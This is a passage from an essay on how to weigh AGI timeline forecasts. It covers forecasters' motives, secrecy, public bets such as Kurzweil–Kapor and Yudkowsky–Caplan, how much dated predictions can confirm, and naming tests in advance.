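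The expert's motive for saying "soon" removes nearly all the statement's value as evidence, but it doesn't make the statement evidence that AI is far away. The listener could conclude that only if they thought the expert was more likely to say "soon" when it is false than when it is true.

An argument that others can check can be judged without considering the motives of the person making it. The accuracy of METR's measurements doesn't depend on whether the people who made them hope for AI or dread it. Brooks may be right that essential ideas are missing even if he enjoys being a sceptic. To rebut either, a critic has to find a mistake in the data or the reasoning.

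Motives still matter a little, because they can affect what people measure and publish. A company may report the tests on which its models improved the most, and a critic may collect only the failures. Someone who suspects bias therefore has good reason to look for omitted evidence, but can't infer from the suspicion what that evidence will show.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Some people who replied to the 2019 essay argued that publishing detailed reasons for expecting AGI soon might help somebody build it. Keeping those reasons private may be responsible, but it leaves everyone else with only the forecaster's word, which is when a suspected motive does the most damage. One person who replied suggested, as a partial solution, that forecasters publish their full probability distributions and say how much depends on private reasons and how much on public ones such as historical base rates.

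Both sides can accuse each other of motivated reasoning, so the accusation rarely helps decide between them. *Motivated reasoning confirmation bias and AI risk theory* argues that people are likely to be overconfident where experts strongly disagree. That warning applies to the reader's own view as much as to anyone else's.

### Checks that work whatever the motive

Armstrong and Sotala suggest judging a prediction without knowing who made it. If that is impossible, readers can imagine hearing it from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If it seems more convincing from one than from another, they are relying on the person rather than the argument. This test works best for predictions by non-experts, since an expert's reputation can be evidence.

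Bets make it costly to say something one doesn't believe. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, payable to charity, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They had to agree on detailed rules for the test, which forced them to specify what would count as passing.

A refusal to bet is harder to interpret. Somebody who gives AGI a 2% chance within ten years should in principle be willing to bet $20 to win $1 that it won't arrive by then. But the gain is only 5% over ten years, or about half a per cent a year, and a savings account might pay more. People who expect AI to destroy the world couldn't collect their winnings. In 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by having Caplan pay $100 immediately. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

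A bet also has to be about something the two people disagree on. A commenter on *Thoughts on short timelines* gave AGI at least a 20% chance by 2030 and offered to bet that AI would soon pass many impressive tests, including high-school mathematics and realistic news writing. Another commenter didn't necessarily doubt this, but thought the hard part was getting a system to coordinate many separate skills, as a company executive has to. AI has since passed those two tests, but this did little to settle their argument.

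Dated predictions have a similar limitation. The post put the chance of AGI within ten years (by late 2028) at no more than 1–2%, and argued against people who said 10%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, a forecaster who said 1.5% will have given that outcome a probability of 98.5%, and one who said 10% will have given it 90%, so the result will favour the first by a factor of only 1.09. If AGI does arrive, the result will favour the second by a factor of nearly seven.

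*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people who fear AI reconsider in January 2028 if life still feels much as it did in 2025. A reply objected that most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly surprise them. For example, someone might give AI a 20% chance of arriving by January 2028 and a 50% chance by 2034. If it hasn't arrived by the first date, they should lower the 50% to 30/80, or about 38%, which is a real change but no reason to abandon the forecast.

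It is more useful to name evidence that could appear sooner. The commenter who doubted that AI could coordinate its skills had said he would be extremely impressed, and would expect AGI earlier, if a program learned to play Atari video games in about as many tries as a person needs. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero came close, matching human testers on the median game after about two hours of practice on each of 26 games. He could still reasonably decide that this mattered less than he had thought, but because he had named the test in advance, he would have to explain why.
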